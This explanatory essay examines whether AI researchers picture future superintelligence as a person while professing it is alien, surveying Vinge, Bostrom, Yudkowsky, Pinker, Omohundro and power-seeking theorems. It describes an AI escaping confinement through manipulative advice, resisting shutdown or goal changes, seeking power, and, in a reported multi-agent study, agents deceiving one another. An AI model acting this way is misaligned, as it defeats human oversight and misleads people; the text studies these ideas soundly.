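# Do AI researchers reason about future superintelligence more anthropomorphically than they profess?

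## The question and the terms it needs

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits to something that is not human, such as a temper to the sea. Writers on artificial intelligence have warned against it for decades, most firmly when discussing superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. No such system exists yet, so anyone predicting how one would behave has to reason from some picture of it. Many AI researchers say they picture it as alien. The question is whether they still do so when they make forecasts, or whether they imagine a very clever person instead, without acknowledging it.

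An imaginary researcher tells a lecture audience that a future AI will be nothing like us. When later asked what would happen if its makers kept it on an isolated computer, the researcher replies that it would resent the confinement and look for a way out. A person who resents being locked up believes that somebody has wronged them, and may go on resenting it long after being released. Nothing in the lecture gave the audience a reason to expect this of a machine. If the researcher made the prediction by asking how a prisoner feels, the reply was based on a different picture of the AI than the lecture was.

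Yet both statements may be true, because "resent" could be a loose word for something that needs no feelings. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) wrote that a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and no desire to "liberate" itself. Another could have the sole goal of making paperclips, and would resist any attempt to change that goal. It would resist because a version of itself with some other goal would make fewer paperclips, which requires no grievance. Our researcher may likewise have meant only that an AI would leave its box because it could do more of its task outside.

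"Nothing like us" may also be a weaker claim than it sounds. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, told the Guardian in October 2026 that "now we're creating alien beings" (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). A few weeks earlier, Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, had quoted his warning that an AI may derive subgoals that make it "want to get rid of people". Hinton reaches that warning by reasoning about goals, and he does not profess that AIs lack desires. The abstract of his MIT talk, *Living with Alien Beings*, disputes the idea that they cannot have emotions or genuine desires. He can therefore call AIs alien and forecast what they will want without contradicting himself.

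The closest published parallel to the imaginary lecture is an older work, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). In it, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA symposium that the arrival of superhuman intelligence is a point where "our models must be discarded". The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could confine such an intelligence and use its results safely. Vinge disagreed, and asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. For every year the prisoner spends thinking, the masters do about half a minute of thinking. Vinge argued that, given some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

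Most of Vinge's argument depends on the difference in speed, which is not a human trait, and he does not predict resentment. But readers who imagine themselves inside the house supply the wish to leave it. Vinge also saw the exercise's weakness. The prisoner has only what he called weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running faster. Strong superhumanity would be different in kind, and he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, at any speed, would add up to a human insight. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence seemed to be based on the weak version, though the best guesses would come from thinking about the strong one. So the suspicion that people forecast a superintelligence by speeding up a human dates back to at least 1993, when Vinge raised it after doing the same thing himself.

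### What the terms mean

This report uses "anthropomorphism" in a neutral sense. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define it as the attribution of human-like properties to non-human things, and add that in the case of AI the word applies whether or not the system's design or behaviour warrants the attribution. Some authors use the word to name a mistake, as Bostrom does when he calls anthropomorphizing superintelligence a rich source of misconceptions. That usage would settle the question in advance, since any human trait in a forecast would count as an error once it was labelled anthropomorphic. Freire, Nahon and colleagues also warn that experts are as prone as anyone to describe AI systems in terms of intentions, and so to assume the agency in dispute.

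Bostrom defines superintelligence much as above, as an intellect that vastly outperforms "the best human brains" in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. Deep Blue, the chess computer, does not qualify because it could do only one thing. The scientific community does not qualify either, because it is too loosely joined to count as an intellect; nobody can hold a conversation with it. The definition does not specify what a superintelligence is made of (Bostrom allows for cultured brain tissue as well as computers) or what goals it has, so two people can accept it in full and still picture quite different agents.

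The last two terms are "professed view" and "working model", which may differ. A professed view is what a person says about an agent when asked directly and given time to think. A working model is the picture of the agent that the person uses to infer or predict what it does. The distinction comes from psychology. *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (Barrett and Keil, 1996) compared the beliefs about God that university students professed with the concepts they used to follow a story.

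Barrett and Keil studied people's concepts of God indirectly because they expected direct questions to produce an abstract theology. A person who pictures God in more human terms may hesitate to say so for fear of sounding childish. They called this problem "theological correctness", and Barrett's *Theological Correctness* (1999) took the phrase for its title. The term now refers to the habit of giving doctrinally proper answers about God on reflection while using a more human concept in other tasks. Philosophy Talk's essay *Theological Correctness Part I* compares this with political correctness but rejects the suggestion of hypocrisy. Its author grew up reciting the Apostles' Creed every Sunday among people who, as far as he could tell, meant what they said. He argues that the professed belief is not a pretence, but that it differs from an ordinary belief, such as the belief that grass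 is green, because it does not guide people's reasoning in the same way.

Heiphetz (2015) reported in a review of the research that adults separate God's mind from human minds much less in their implicit responses than in their explicit ones. AI researchers might show a similar gap, since they too have a respectable answer to give, and one who told a seminar that the machine would have hurt feelings might well sound childish. But the finding is about God, and applying it to AI researchers is an analogy. They study AI for a living and can inspect the systems they build, and they may or may not resemble believers in this respect.

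### Three questions in one

People who accuse AI researchers of anthropomorphism usually mean that researchers reason about superintelligence more anthropomorphically than they profess, that this affects their forecasts, and that it makes the forecasts worse. These three claims need separate evidence.

To show that the gap exists, one has to compare the professed view and the working model of the same person. If some researchers profess that superintelligence will be alien while others forecast something like a person, that is an ordinary disagreement, and none of them need be inconsistent. A forecaster who has a very human picture of AI and professes the same picture when asked does not show the gap either.

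A gap between how researchers profess to reason and how they do reason may not affect their forecasts. A researcher might picture a superintelligence as a resentful prisoner in conversation, yet take the figures in a published forecast entirely from trends in computing costs. Evidence of an effect would have to show that the forecast changes when the researcher's picture of the system changes.

If the gap between what researchers profess and how they reason does affect their forecasts, it might improve them, depending on what the human model replaces. Read strictly, the statement that all our models must be discarded yields no forecast, and a rough human model could easily do better if the AI turned out to resemble people in the respects that matter. The same model could do harm in other cases. Suppose the keepers of a confined AI expect it to resent them, so they treat it courteously and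 explain their reasons. If the AI wants to escape only because escaping serves its goal, the courtesy will make no difference, and the keepers may feel safer than they are. Nobody can yet check such forecasts against a real superintelligence, so for now the evidence has to come from weaker systems and from the logic of the arguments.

### What a forecast can borrow from people

A forecaster can borrow human motives, mental limits, social habits, or just a unit of measurement to describe superintelligence. Some of these borrowings reveal much more than others about the forecaster's working model of it.

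The resentful prisoner is an example of a borrowed motive. Pride and ambition are others. Fortune reported that Hinton expects a superintelligence to have a strong desire to survive and to gain more control, which sounds like ambition. But survival and control are useful for almost any purpose, and this is the basis of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. The same prediction can therefore come from a borrowed motive or from this argument, but the two imply different behavior. An ambitious person tends to enjoy power for its own sake and to want more of it after the job is done, whereas an agent that sought control purely as a means would give it up whenever that served its goal better. A forecaster who expects a superintelligence to keep control even then has probably been thinking of a person.

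Mental limits are easier to miss, because they usually enter a forecast without any argument. Barrett and Keil suggest that our everyday psychology may treat a mind as something that attends to one matter at a time. A forecast might, for example, have a superintelligence fail to notice a team of engineers at the power supply because it is busy outwitting another team. Another might assume that it needs years of practice to become persuasive, as a young barrister might. Bostrom points out that artificial minds are software, so they are easy to copy once the hardware is there; an AI with two teams to watch could run two copies. A real system will have limits of its own, and a forecast that derives them from the hardware isn't anthropomorphic. But a forecaster who would agree with Bostrom if asked, and still expects the machine to be distracted, is clearly reasoning more anthropomorphically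 than they profess, because it is hard to see what argument the distraction could be shorthand for.

Social habits include gratitude and loyalty. Someone who predicts that a superintelligence will spare its makers because they made it is attributing human gratitude to it. Hinton's best-known suggestion looks similar, but it is a proposal about design. Rogelberg reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (August 2025) that Hinton proposed giving AI a "maternal instinct", with humanity in the position of the baby. According to Fortune, a baby's hold over its mother is the only example Hinton can cite of a more intelligent being under the sway of a less intelligent one. Someone who expected the machine to care for us of its own accord would see no need to build the caring in. The proposal still relies on the human model to a lesser extent, since it assumes that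 something like a mother's instinct would have the same effects in a superintelligence as it has in mothers.

That leaves the human yardstick, a measure of what AI can do in human terms, such as "human-level". It is the weakest sign of a human working model, because it compares how well two things perform and leaves open how they do it. Engineers rate motors in horsepower without assuming that motors work like horses. Bostrom can consistently measure superintelligence against human brains and deny that artificial intellects need have humanlike motives or a humanlike psyche. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, uses the yardstick while complaining that it fits poorly. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that the intelligence of current systems is "not directly comparable to human intelligence", and that to become very useful or very dangerous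 an AI need only surpass *enough* human capabilities. The yardstick becomes a model only when a forecaster infers a whole human profile from a single measurement, and concludes, for instance, that a system that drafts contracts as well as a lawyer must also have a lawyer's sense of when a client is lying.

The question has three main answers, and more than one may hold, because a forecast can have good grounds for attributing a human motive to a superintelligence but none for attributing a human limit. The first is that the gap exists and misleads researchers, who say a superintelligence would be alien but make mistaken forecasts because they imagine it as a person. The second is that the human words are shorthand, either for arguments about goals and means or for what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals,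 whatever is inside it. The third is that the human model is largely right, because today's AI systems learned from an enormous amount of human writing and may have acquired many human ways from it.

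## The case that researchers profess an alien and forecast a person

People who fear superintelligence and people who find the fear silly often both start from the premise that evolution did not make AI systems, so nobody should expect them to have the motives it gave humans. The sceptics conclude that a superintelligence would not want to rule anybody, while the worriers conclude that it would have no reason to care what happens to us. Each camp then thinks the other has forecast an AI with human motives.

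Some of the accused have put their professed views in writing, so either accusation, if true, may show a gap between what a person professes and how that same person forecasts. The blogger Milan, in *General artificial intelligences will be aliens*, quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thinks most AIs will probably be "extremely alien", and sees no reason to expect love, hate or pride to motivate a generic one. Someone who believes this but makes forecasts that depend on a machine's pride is reasoning more anthropomorphically than they profess.

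### Projected ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) argues in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means of reaching a goal, whatever the goal is, so intelligence alone would not make a machine want to depose its masters. He traces that desire in some intelligent humans to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". He finds it telling that many techno-prophets never consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems and uninterested in dominating anyone. That omission may be a fair hint about where the forecasts come from, though Pinker's alternative is also modelled on humans.

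Three years later Pinker reconstructed the reasoning behind the fear in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. The reasoning was that humans have domesticated or exterminated many less intelligent animals, and technologically advanced societies have treated less advanced ones in much the same way, so a super-smart AI would do the same to us. Pinker objects that these examples all come from one species, in which reasoning comes with a desire to beat rivals and amass resources. He argues that an engineered mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

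Pinker also thinks that people who fear AI notice that some humans are cleverer than others and extend that scale upwards. He told Quillette (2018) that general AI is probably an incoherent concept, "a sloppy extrapolation of individual differences among human beings". Parts of his case have aged badly, notably his confidence that progress in AI was slow, but his claim that people are projecting human traits onto AI does not depend on them.

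In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar charge and explained how the confusion might have arisen. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them gain status and reproduce, so we tend to conflate intelligence with the drive to dominate. Biological intelligence, they argue, is an adaptation like horns, which do not create a desire to fight. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Had we evolved from elephants, we might associate intelligence with cooperation. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight over mates, which LeCun and Zador take as a sign that dominance is linked more to testosterone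 than to intelligence.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thought that the projected human was, more specifically, a Silicon Valley capitalist. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and destroys civilization to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Unlike an alpha male, this machine does not seek to rule anybody, and human extinction is a side effect. But Chiang thought it behaves as every technology start-up would like to, growing exponentially, destroying its competitors and ignoring everything except its one measure of success. He wrote that one could with equal justification imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician proving theorems that no human can follow. Silicon Valley instead imagined "no-holds-barred capitalism", and so "unconsciously created a devil in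 their own image". He thought the fear was probably genuine.

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao argues that the mistake begins before anyone gives the machine a motive. He uses "hyperanthropomorphic projection" for attributing to AI "super" versions of traits that people perceive in themselves but understand poorly, such as consciousness, intentionality and general intelligence. Writing when GPT-3 was a leading language model, he suspected that people who sincerely fear AI do this unconsciously, in several steps. They know intelligence from their own case, where it belongs to a being with experiences. They set the experiences aside and track something countable, such as how many moves ahead a program looks in Go. They extend the trend, treat the bigger number as more intelligence, and assume that sentience and the other traits have grown with it. Then, without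 any argument, they treat the resulting "superintelligence" as a being with experiences and predict its behaviour from the traits they have given it. Rao objects to the counting step on the grounds that a printed bus schedule arguably thinks a thousand moves ahead.

Of the four accusations, Rao's best explains how somebody could sincerely say that a superintelligence would be alien and still forecast something like a person, because the forecaster believes they are extrapolating a number. But it relies on his premise that only something with experiences can be intelligent in the relevant sense. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contains an example that challenges this premise. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without enjoying chess or wanting to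 prove itself the best. Rao could reply that a chess computer poses only the ordinary risks of a machine, but he would then need to explain why a machine would need experiences to plan in the wider world when Deep Blue needed none to plan in chess.

### Projected decency

The worriers' accusation is older. Yudkowsky made it in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). The draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) begins by arguing that humans evolved to predict one another by putting themselves in the other person's place, because every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was a fellow human.

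This works because people are so alike, and Yudkowsky argues that evolution could hardly have made them any other way. If a complex adaptation needed ten genes, and half the population carried each one independently, only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten. Natural selection can therefore build complex machinery only from genes that nearly everyone has. An AI need not share any of that machinery, and two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia.

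Yudkowsky's main illustration is the pulp-magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably saw attractiveness as a property of the woman and did not consider the monster's mind at all, rather than reasoning that all minds have the same tastes. If challenged, he might reply that an advanced insect would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. Yudkowsky calls this a "fallacy-at-one-remove". The reply explains how the monster could acquire the taste, but the monster would want to acquire it only if it already had human preferences.

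The chapter's practical worry is that researchers will build an AI they don't understand and expect it to be friendly without knowing in detail what would make it friendly. The claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI would come to see that hurting people is wrong resembles the artist's excuse. Someone who makes this claim still has to explain why the AI would act on that realization, and saying that a decent person would do so doesn't explain it.

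Yudkowsky also accuses people of projecting human weakness. He says the word "intelligence" makes them think of a starving professor, when they should think of the species that walked on the Moon. So they assume that a gun would beat intelligence, "as if guns had grown on trees". In the Popular Science extract, Pinker wrote that without human cooperation a power-hungry AI would remain an "impotent brain in a vat", which fits the complaint. But his reason applies to any mind, because a machine that designs a better chip still needs a factory, energy and imported materials to make it.

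Bostrom (2012) wrote in *The Superintelligent Will* that an AI's motives could be "far less human-like" than those of a space alien. The alien presumably evolved, so it might well care about food, injury and its offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might even resent free-riders or worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things, and its sole goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom thinks such a mind would be easier to build than one with human values. He makes an exception for a digital copy of a human brain, which might inherit the motives of the original.

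The remark counts against predictions of a vengeful AI as much as predictions of a kind one, and some people who worry about AI accept this. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument that AIs will turn on humanity because people made them work without pay, even though that argument would support their own conclusion.

Some sceptics seem to assume that a superintelligence would have human good sense. Chiang used to find it odd that these imaginary machines could solve problems beyond any human, yet could not step back and ask whether their plan was a good idea, as almost every adult has done. A superintelligent AI, he wrote, "ought to realize" that covering the planet in strawberry fields is in nobody's interest. But stepping back helps only if the machine has some other standard for judging the plan. A machine that valued only strawberries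 could reflect on its plan and decide to plant more. Chiang therefore expected a superintelligence to behave like a sensible adult in the same essay in which he professed that it might take almost any form. He may have meant the strawberry remark mainly as a rebuke to companies, his real subject, and he is a science-fiction writer, so the remark is not evidence about AI researchers.

It is harder to judge whether Pinker reasons anthropomorphically. He argues that an AI clever enough to rewire brains would not wreak havoc by misunderstanding an instruction, because interpreting what a speaker means is part of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it would understand, but fear that it would not care. Pinker's argument works only if the AI also has the goal of obeying, and by his own account intelligence does not supply goals. The step from understanding to obedience may seem small because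 a human assistant who understood an instruction would usually carry it out. Pinker also expects engineers to build in safeguards with the same common sense that they apply to table saws. That may be too trusting, but it is not anthropomorphic, because it attributes good sense to humans.

### The psychological reason to expect a gap

In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed a general theory of when people anthropomorphise. It predicts that people do so more when knowledge about humans is accessible and applicable, when they want to deal effectively with the thing they are anthropomorphising, and when they lack social connection to other humans and want it. Superintelligence does not exist yet, which strengthens some of these factors and weakens others.

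Everyone knows about humans, and Epley says in an article from Chicago Booth, his business school, that the only lens we have for viewing the world is human. Someone who meets an unfamiliar machine can start by assuming it is like a human and correct that assumption by watching what it does. Nobody can watch a superintelligence, so the assumption may go uncorrected. The usual definition of superintelligence reinforces it by comparing the machine with the best human minds. However, features such as eyes or a voice help to trigger the idea of a human, and an unobserved system has neither unless the forecaster imagines them or borrows them from today's chatbots.

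The need to predict should have a stronger effect. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a chapter by Adam Waytz, traces this factor to White (1959), who called the desire for control, predictability and understanding "effectance motivation". *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reported that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism. A superintelligence would be very hard to predict, and a wrong prediction could be disastrous. Forecasters therefore have a strong reason to ask what a person would do, unless they can base their predictions on something else, such as a trend in computing costs or an argument about which means suit which goals.

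The wish for company probably matters least, since nobody can keep company with a system that does not exist. It might lead someone who hopes superintelligence will be a friend or mentor to expect a kind machine rather than a tyrant.

Even at full strength, these three factors would show only that forecasters picture something human. Ambition and decency are both human, so the theory supports both accusations equally. It also doesn't predict a gap between what researchers profess and what they forecast, because someone who pictures something human might say so openly, as Hinton more or less does. A gap also requires something that keeps the professed view alien. That may be the fear of sounding childish, which Barrett and Keil suspected in religious believers, since both camps treat anthropomorphism as an embarrassing mistake and accuse each other of it in print.

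In *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) argue that the need for competence affects experts as well as laypeople. Academics depend on publications and citations for promotion, and demand for machine-learning skills grew by more than 500 per cent between 2010 and 2020. Experts are therefore under pressure to show command of a technology whose inner workings are hard to understand. According to the theory, this pressure should encourage anthropomorphism.

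One experiment by Altmeyer and colleagues shows how an expert might be misled. They took a language model that other researchers had trained to classify statements by the US Federal Reserve, and fitted a simple formula that predicted inflation from the model's internal activity. When they gave the model made-up sentences about rising and falling numbers of birds, the predicted inflation rose and fell too, though by somewhat less than it did for sentences about prices. Without this test, an enthusiast might have taken the formula's predictions as a sign that the model understood the economy.

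The experiment shows that the trap exists, but not how often AI researchers fall into it, and it concerns claims about present systems. Career pressure also fits the theory less well than Altmeyer and colleagues suggest. Effectance motivation is a desire to predict and control the thing being anthropomorphized, whereas an academic who needs publications has to impress reviewers, and might do that best by sounding unsentimental. Altmeyer and colleagues also cite Epley and colleagues' view that even weak, metaphorical anthropomorphism may affect how people behave towards a thing, which applies to anyone who claims to use human words loosely.

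### What the accusers would have to show

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander thought that Chiang's accusation was much too easy to make. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he parodied it by applying the same method to physics and biology. The method would imply that Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because he was a superstar who helped science departments suck up resources that should have gone to the humanities, and that Watson and Crick discovered a molecule with two intertwined strands because they worked closely together. Alexander wrote that he is very reluctant to diagnose projection in a patient he does not know well, because a woman who says that her husband hates their children may be right. He also disputed Chiang's history, saying that the theory came from Bostrom in Oxford and from Yudkowsky,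 and that Silicon Valley took it up later.

The parody shows that a charge of projection can sound plausible when it is false, but Chiang's may still be true. Technology billionaires may have found Bostrom's theory convincing precisely because the machine in it reminded them of themselves. In the quarrel between the two camps, both may be right about each other, or neither may be. People can be ambitious, kind, obsessive or lazy, so a critic can find a human original for almost any predicted behaviour. To support the charge, the critic has to show how the forecaster arrived at the prediction, but all these accusers worked from stories and published scenarios. Yudkowsky, for example, only guesses at what the magazine artist "probably" failed to ask.

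Researchers' disclaimers do not prove that they avoid anthropomorphism. Bostrom objected when Stephen Omohundro, who shares his concern about the goals of advanced AI, wrote of "AI drives", because the word suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. He noted that we would not normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns. This objection is careful, but it is evidence of what he professes rather than how he reasons. Yudkowsky holds that anthropomorphism happens without intent or awareness and "in the face of apparent knowledge", and cites Barrett and Keil's experiment in support. If he is right, he and Bostrom could also anthropomorphize without noticing.

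Bostrom's remark about the space alien describes what an AI can be, so a forecaster who expects a humanlike AI can accept it and still be right about the systems that people actually build. To show that the forecaster is wrong, Bostrom would have to show that those systems will be among the alien ones. His 2014 book argues that they will be, because love, hate and pride are complex adaptations that would take "deliberate expensive effort to recreate". Whether that is true depends on how engineers make the AI.

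Yudkowsky would have to distinguish optimists who trust the engineers from those who trust the machine. LeCun and Zador expect robots to remain under human command because humans will set the robots' goals, and they could be badly wrong about that without anthropomorphizing. A more likely example of anthropomorphism would be someone who thinks the engineers have failed to build in any concern for people but still expects the machine to show mercy.

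Chiang would need to show that forecasts vary with the forecaster's surroundings, for example, that people who learned about superintelligence in Silicon Valley predict a more ruthless machine than equally well-informed people elsewhere. Rao would need to show that the hidden assumption of an experiencing being affects the forecasts. One could ask forecasters to assume that a system has no experiences and see whether they fear it less.

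To make this case, Pinker, LeCun and Zador would have to find a forecaster who agrees that intelligence doesn't come with any goals, and show that the takeover this person predicts depends on the machine wanting power for its own sake. Bostrom would be a poor example, because he expects an AI to protect itself in order to achieve its goal, even if it doesn't value survival in itself.

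## The case that human words stand for arguments that need no human model

When doctors say that bacteria resist antibiotics, they mean that the bacteria a drug fails to kill multiply until they make up most of the population. They don't imagine that the bacteria are stubborn. A forecaster who says that a superintelligence would resist shutdown, want more computers or deceive its makers could offer the same defence. On this view, the human verbs are shorthand for claims about which actions serve a goal or which systems survive selection. The defence works only if somebody can state those claims in full without assuming that the system thinks like a person.

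### Goals and means

Bostrom starts with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis does not deny that some goals are foolish. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain like anyone else, except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. This man could be a superb planner even if he is irrational.

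The thesis is only about what is possible, and it predicts very little on its own, because a machine that could have any goal might do anything. The predictions come from instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out before Bostrom in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) and later summarized in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). A machine whose goal is to play good chess can't play once somebody turns it off, so it should try to stay on. The same reasoning implies that it should gather resources, copy itself, improve its algorithms and resist any change to its goal. Omohundro says that the logic also covers committees, companies and bacteria, and complains that critics dismiss it as "anthropomorphizing". He allows exceptions for perverse goals, such as turning oneself off.

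His vocabulary gives grounds for the complaint. He defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. That definition is harmless enough, but in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) he likens these tendencies to "human or animal drives". In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, he predicts that a chess robot would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess. He also imagines engineers making a machine feel nauseous at the thought of changing its own code.

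The argument still holds without any of that. The sociopath illustrates its conclusion but is not one of its premises. The robot ranks possible futures by how many games it wins in them and picks the action that leads to the highest-ranked one. It ranks futures in which somebody unplugs it lower, because they contain fewer wins. If it can easily prevent that, it will. If it predicts that the engineer will keep trying, it will look for a permanent way to stop the engineer, and its ranking doesn't count murder against a future.

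Omohundro also recommends laws and enforcement for machines, modelled on those that restrain human sociopaths. He suggests in the same essay that a criminal machine might agree to add law-abiding terms to its goals to avoid confinement. Prison deters people partly because they hate being there, but a chess robot could accept such a bargain simply because it expects to play more chess that way.

Some of the argument's predictions differ from what one would expect of a person. Someone about to die would take little comfort in an identical twin's survival. Bostrom points out that software able to copy itself need not protect any particular copy as long as its goal carries on, so he treats keeping the goal as more basic than survival. He also imagines an agent whose only goal is to have 32 paperclips. Most people would count them and stop. An agent that maximizes expected value, and has no better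 use for spare resources, would keep counting and acquire more resources for further checks, because each check slightly raises the chance that there are 32.

Even revenge can be derived without a human model. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent in a conflict might add retaliation to its own goals, even when retaliating would harm it, because an enemy who sees the change will hesitate to attack. This deterrence works only if the enemy can see the change, so the argument can't support a forecast that a superintelligence will hold a secret grudge, as people often do.

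### Counting the outcomes

A prediction about shutdown can come from ignorance of a machine's goal. Suppose accepting shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the machine bring about any one of three others. Somebody who knows nothing about its goal draws a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest value, so the probability that the best one requires staying on is 3 in 4. If staying on allowed 99 outcomes instead of three, the probability would be 99 in 100.

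This calculation doesn't assume that the machine fears death. In the fourth case the machine accepts shutdown because it values shutdown most. The odds favour avoiding shutdown because the machine can choose which outcome it gets. If one of the three outcomes were picked at random instead, and the values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the machine would favour shutdown about half the time.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved theorems that generalize this reasoning. They cite LeCun and Zador's article as an example of the accusation of projection. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it, roughly, as the best result the agent can get from a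 given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state in the example above scores 1/2, while staying on scores 3/4, the average of the highest of three random draws. "Seeking power" in this sense means moving to states with higher scores, which includes much that isn't ambition in the ordinary sense, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man.

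The proofs rely on rearranging values among outcomes, not on random draws. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders, and in 18 of them the highest value lands on an outcome that requires staying on. Turner and colleagues apply the same kind of swapping to whole environments. When the options on one side of a choice contain a copy of the options on the other side, every reward function that favours the smaller side has a rearranged version that favours the larger. They conclude that the tendency to seek power comes from these symmetries in the environment, not from anthropomorphism.

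The theorems apply only when the environment has finitely many states and the agent knows which one it is in and acts optimally. Learned systems rarely act optimally in complicated settings. The result about avoiding shutdown applies to an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so temporary gains and losses don't count. "Most" reward functions means most rearrangements of a reward function, with each counted equally, which is not how engineers choose rewards. Turner and colleagues state most of these limits and say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also found exceptions, including a small environment where the move that gives the agent more power is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

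### Predicting without looking inside

Human words can also be defended without a theorem, because they help predict what a system will do. Anyone who plays against a chess computer can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, without knowing how the program works. Dennett calls this approach the intentional stance. Freire and colleagues caution that its success is not evidence that the system really has intentions, and that such a claim would need separate support.

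*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, November 2026) uses the stance to justify its own language. The paper describes a simulated company chat in which AI agents had to divide up work on behalf of the employees they represented. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had each told colleagues in confidence that they would not work with Bob because of repeated harassment, but the plan required one of them to. When other agents demanded reasons, Alice's and Carol's agents could not at once be honest, keep the secret and get their employee the task she wanted. The main analysis covered agents built on open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. Of the 135 agents that tried to keep their employee away from Bob, 107 gave false or misleading reasons without being told to.

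Taraz and colleagues describe these agents as deceiving one another, and anticipate the objection. They answer that they make no claim about mental states, and that people can forecast the second half of a run far better if they infer the agent's goal from the first half. In one of their side experiments, Alice wanted to avoid Bob. A colleague asked her agent to keep four o'clock free for a task, and Bob then proposed a meeting at the same hour. In 8 runs out of 10, the agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cited the earlier appointment as a fixed obstacle to working with Bob. When the experimenters removed Alice's wish to avoid him, agents usually asked the colleague to move the appointment. An observer who knew only that the agent was "trying to avoid Bob" could have predicted this difference.

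How much the word "deceive" stands for depends on its definition. Taraz and colleagues count any systematic attempt to make another agent believe something false, whatever the intention. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues also require the deceiver to privately hold an accurate picture of the facts, and say experimenters who can't establish this should be careful with the word. By that standard the evidence is mixed. In 20 of the 41 cases of outright false claims, the agent's written reasoning acknowledged that the claim was false or unverified before the agent posted it, but in 18 of those 20 the agent then argued the doubt away. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues trace such difficulties to the concept of intention, which deception and power-seeking both rely on and which has no agreed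 formal definition.

Researchers who use human words as shorthand can also slip into meaning them literally. Directly after disclaiming any view about mental states, Taraz and colleagues write that their agents "rarely experience this as deception". That may be only loose phrasing, but forecasting what the agents will post doesn't require assuming that they experience anything. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues, more harshly, that words such as "goals" and "scheming" carry their everyday human meaning to the public and to investors, while experts keep a narrow technical meaning to fall back on when challenged. If this is right, a researcher could sincerely offer the technical meaning when questioned and still think with the everyday one the rest of the time.

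The intentional stance also helps less with superintelligence than with a conversation about staffing. Taraz and colleagues could infer an agent's goal from the first half of a run. No one has observed a superintelligence act, so a forecaster must infer its goal from something else, perhaps its makers' intentions, or base predictions on means that would serve almost any goal.

### The opposite mistake

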